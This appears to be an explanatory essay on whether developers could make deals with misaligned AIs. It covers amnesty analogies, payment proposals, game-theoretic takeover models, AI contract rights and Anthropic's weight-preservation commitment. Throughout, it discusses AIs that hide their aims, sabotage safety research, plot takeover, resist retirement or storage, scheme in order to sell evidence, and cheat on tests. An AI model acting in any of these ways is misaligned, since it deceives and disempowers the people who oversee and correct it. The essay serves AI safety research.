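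Uganda's Amnesty Act of 2000 offered a pardon to rebels who reported to the authorities, gave up their weapons and renounced rebellion. More than 20,000 people accepted. Many came from the Lord's Resistance Army, whose leader, Joseph Kony, never signed a peace agreement. His followers could accept the amnesty without his consent, although the group severely punished people it caught trying to escape. The state later gave other commanders reason to doubt that the amnesty would cover them. Thomas Kwoyelo, a captured commander, applied for amnesty in 2010, but prosecutors put him on trial, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

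### Paying AIs to cooperate

In *Making deals with early schemers* (Redwood Research, 2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose a comparable offer to AIs that secretly work against their developers but have at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future. The developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security flaws it knew about. The trustees could spend some of the money once the developer had confirmed part of the AI's cooperation, but most of it would stay in escrow until investigators could judge the AI's whole record.

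An AI in this position has few good alternatives to bargaining with people. It can expect a more capable model to replace it soon, and that model may not share its aims. It could secretly help its successor in the hope of a reward, but the two can't agree on terms beforehand because the successor doesn't exist yet, whereas people can make it an offer now.

Lukas Finnveden, also of Redwood Research, argues in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* (2025) that payment is more promising when AIs are disunited. If all AIs formed one coalition and all people another, and each side valued every additional share of the future as much as the last, one side's gain would be the other's loss, so they would have almost nothing to trade.

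Suppose that twenty AIs with different aims have a 40 per cent chance of seizing power together, after which one of them, chosen at random, will get everything. Each AI has a 2 per cent chance of winning, so a credible offer of slightly more than 2 per cent of the prize should persuade any of them to change sides. A united coalition would demand more than 40 per cent. People may not need to make a deal with all twenty, since one informer could expose the plan. A lack of shared command therefore makes a collective settlement harder but lets people win over individual AIs with smaller offers.

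Finnveden also roughly estimated how much paying AIs could reduce the risk of an AI takeover if a leading company promised 10 per cent of its shares for this purpose. He put the chance that payment would persuade a given AI to cooperate at 15 per cent, then halved it, partly because some AIs might cooperate anyway. He assumed that cooperation would reduce the takeover risk by 17 percentage points. He multiplied the result by 20 per cent, his estimate of how likely AIs are to develop and hide aims of their own, and by 55 per cent, because people might discover those aims without a deal. This gave a reduction of about 0.14 percentage points. He warns readers not to take the numbers at face value, but thinks they justify further work.

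### Contracts as a standing offer

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law could reduce the risk of conflict by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They start from a game in which people and AIs have conflicting goals, and each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Shutting an AI down or retraining it counts as an attack by people. Each cell gives the AIs' payoff first and the people's second.

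| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and receive 1,000 each, although they would each receive 3,000 if neither attacked. Threatening to punish the AIs does little to deter them, because they already expect people to shut them down.

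A right not to be deleted may not solve the problem either. In Salib and Goldstein's model, people would respect this right but still make the AIs work for them. The AIs would accept this only if obedience were worth more than 1,000 to them, and people would prefer it to leaving the AIs alone only if they kept more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met if the two sides have 5,000 to divide, but not if they have 3,999. The AIs would also have to believe that people will continue to honour the right as AIs become more capable.

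Trade is different because both sides gain from every exchange, and an attack would end those gains. Suppose trade adds 300 a year to each side's 3,000. After seven years, peace is worth 5,100 to each, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. But a side that stays peaceful while the other attacks still gets nothing, whereas it would get 1,000 by attacking too. On these figures, trade makes peace a stable outcome, but mutual attack is still stable too, so each side has to believe that the other will choose peace.

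Salib and Goldstein model all AIs as one player. They think this is plausible if the first human-level AIs are copies with identical goals and can coordinate. In a leaderless campaign the AIs cannot coordinate, so the model does not fully apply. Their remedy, which includes letting AIs sign contracts, could still work because each AI could sign its own without a leader's approval. But one AI's contracts would not restrain the others, and people attacked by one AI might turn against all of them.

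### One offer and many instances

When a developer makes a deal with an AI in one conversation, other instances of the model do not automatically learn of it. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) questions whether such a deal would bind them. It is also unclear who the other party to the deal is. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* lists candidates that include a model's weights, a single instance with its prompt, and a larger system made up of many instances.

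An experiment with Claude 3 Opus suggests that instances of the same model often, but not always, respond to an offer in the same way. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, gave the model a chance to object to tasks, in some cases offering to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Transformer reports that the researchers paid the $4,000 and that the model took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time. The same weights therefore produced different decisions. Offering money had no more effect than letting the model take its objections to Fish.

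How much this inconsistency matters depends on what the developer wants from the trade. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, one instance can be enough to provide evidence of misalignment, but a promise not to seize power requires nearly every instance in a high-stakes position to comply. If two hundred agents decide independently and each has a 1 per cent chance of providing evidence, at least one probably will. But if each has a 99 per cent chance of keeping a promise, there is only a 13 per cent chance that all of them will.

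An isolated AI also has more to offer than an isolated militant. It cannot name accomplices it has never met, but it may know of a prompt that makes other instances of the same model misbehave, and revealing that prompt could expose all of them.

Developers can also spread the terms of a deal in ways that governments cannot. Stastny and colleagues suggest asking the AI to write a summary for use in later prompts, or training it on documents about the agreement. But a developer could use the same methods to make a model believe in an agreement that never existed.

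### Why an AI might doubt the promise

AIs have good reason to suspect that a developer's offer is fake. Developers often test models in invented situations, control much of what the models see and can erase their memory of a negotiation. An AI that admits to a hidden aim may receive no reward and then lose the aim in retraining. It cannot take the developer to court, because it isn't a legal person. Even an honest company may be unable to keep a promise that depends on future governments.

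These doubts mean that people must offer AIs more to get a deal. In one of Finnveden's examples, people offer a united group of AIs half of all future resources. There is a 50 per cent chance that people will keep the promise, and the AIs halve the value again because they cannot fully trust the evidence. The offer is then worth 12.5 per cent of future resources to them, enough to outweigh a takeover attempt with about a 10 per cent chance of success. An AI with the same doubts but only a 1 per cent chance of taking over would want more than 4 per cent of future resources.

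In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Finnveden proposes that a company choose a piece of text and promise never to lie to its models when that text is present. The company would prevent ordinary users from entering the text, and could still use invented situations in tests that leave it out. He also proposes compensating AIs that suffer because they helped people, especially if somebody deceived them. A company can start earning trust now by keeping small promises. Italian prisoners could see that courts had reduced the sentences of militants who cooperated earlier. A model might likewise learn from its training data that Greenblatt and Fish paid the $4,000, but only if it believed those data.

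The taxonomy favours payments that an AI can verify and people cannot take back, rather than promises about the distant future. Finnveden also sees some reason for optimism because the most dangerous AIs will probably be good at recognising false information. A developer would probably have little to fear from an AI that could be made to believe anything. An AI that can detect fakes may also be able to recognise a genuine offer.

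In November 2025 Anthropic promised, without requiring anything in return, to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retiring it and records the model's preferences about future models, though it did not promise to act on them. No AI has to accept these terms on behalf of the others, so the lack of a leader doesn't matter. Storing weights is also cheap, which makes the promise easier to believe.

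The commitment may make retirement less threatening to a model that cares about its own survival. But stored weights do nothing until somebody runs them. One reader of Finnveden's notes objected to a similar proposal, arguing that an AI trying to finish a task would resist being put into storage because it could not do the task there. Anthropic's promise also applies regardless of how a model behaves, so it does not directly reward cooperation.

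### Checking what the AI does in return

If an AI accepts an offer, the developer needs to know whether it is keeping its side. Evidence of misalignment is usually the easiest to check. For example, if an AI reveals a prompt that makes other instances misbehave, the developer can try it. The quality of the AI's safety research may take months or years to judge, and a promise not to seize power is even harder to verify, because the AI could be waiting for a better opportunity.

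Stastny and colleagues suggest keeping detailed records so that investigators with better tools can later establish whether the AI sabotaged its work. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* also recommends paying AIs once it is very easy to check that they cooperated. But an AI that cares only about the near future would have little use for a delayed payment. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, describes a further condition, that people should verify that the AI would spend its payment acceptably.

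An AI with no hidden aim might also accept a deal. Suppose that 10 per cent of models are misaligned. Half of these would confess if offered a deal, and so would a tenth of the other models, perhaps because the wording of the offer encouraged it. Only 36 per cent of the models that confessed would be misaligned, so the developer should ask for proof before keeping its side of the deal.

Transformer points out that a model offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming might decide to scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. Italy's laws created a milder version of this risk because the militants most deeply involved often had the most valuable information.

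### Agents with no demand to meet

Bargaining also requires an AI to have a goal that people can reasonably satisfy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. OpenAI could easily have given them all passing marks, but that would have made the test useless and might have taught later agents to cheat.

Offering credit to agents that correctly reported an impossible task might have worked better. It would have given them an honest way to succeed, and each could have accepted the offer without a leader. But this would have been closer to improving the test than to bargaining, and OpenAI would have needed to know beforehand that impossible tasks were leading agents to cheat.

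An agent whose aim ends with its task would have little reason to value a payment years later. Agents that turn against their operators only after an unexpected trigger would be even harder to bargain with. They would have no demands before the trigger, and by the time their operators learned what the agents wanted, hundreds of them might already have acted.
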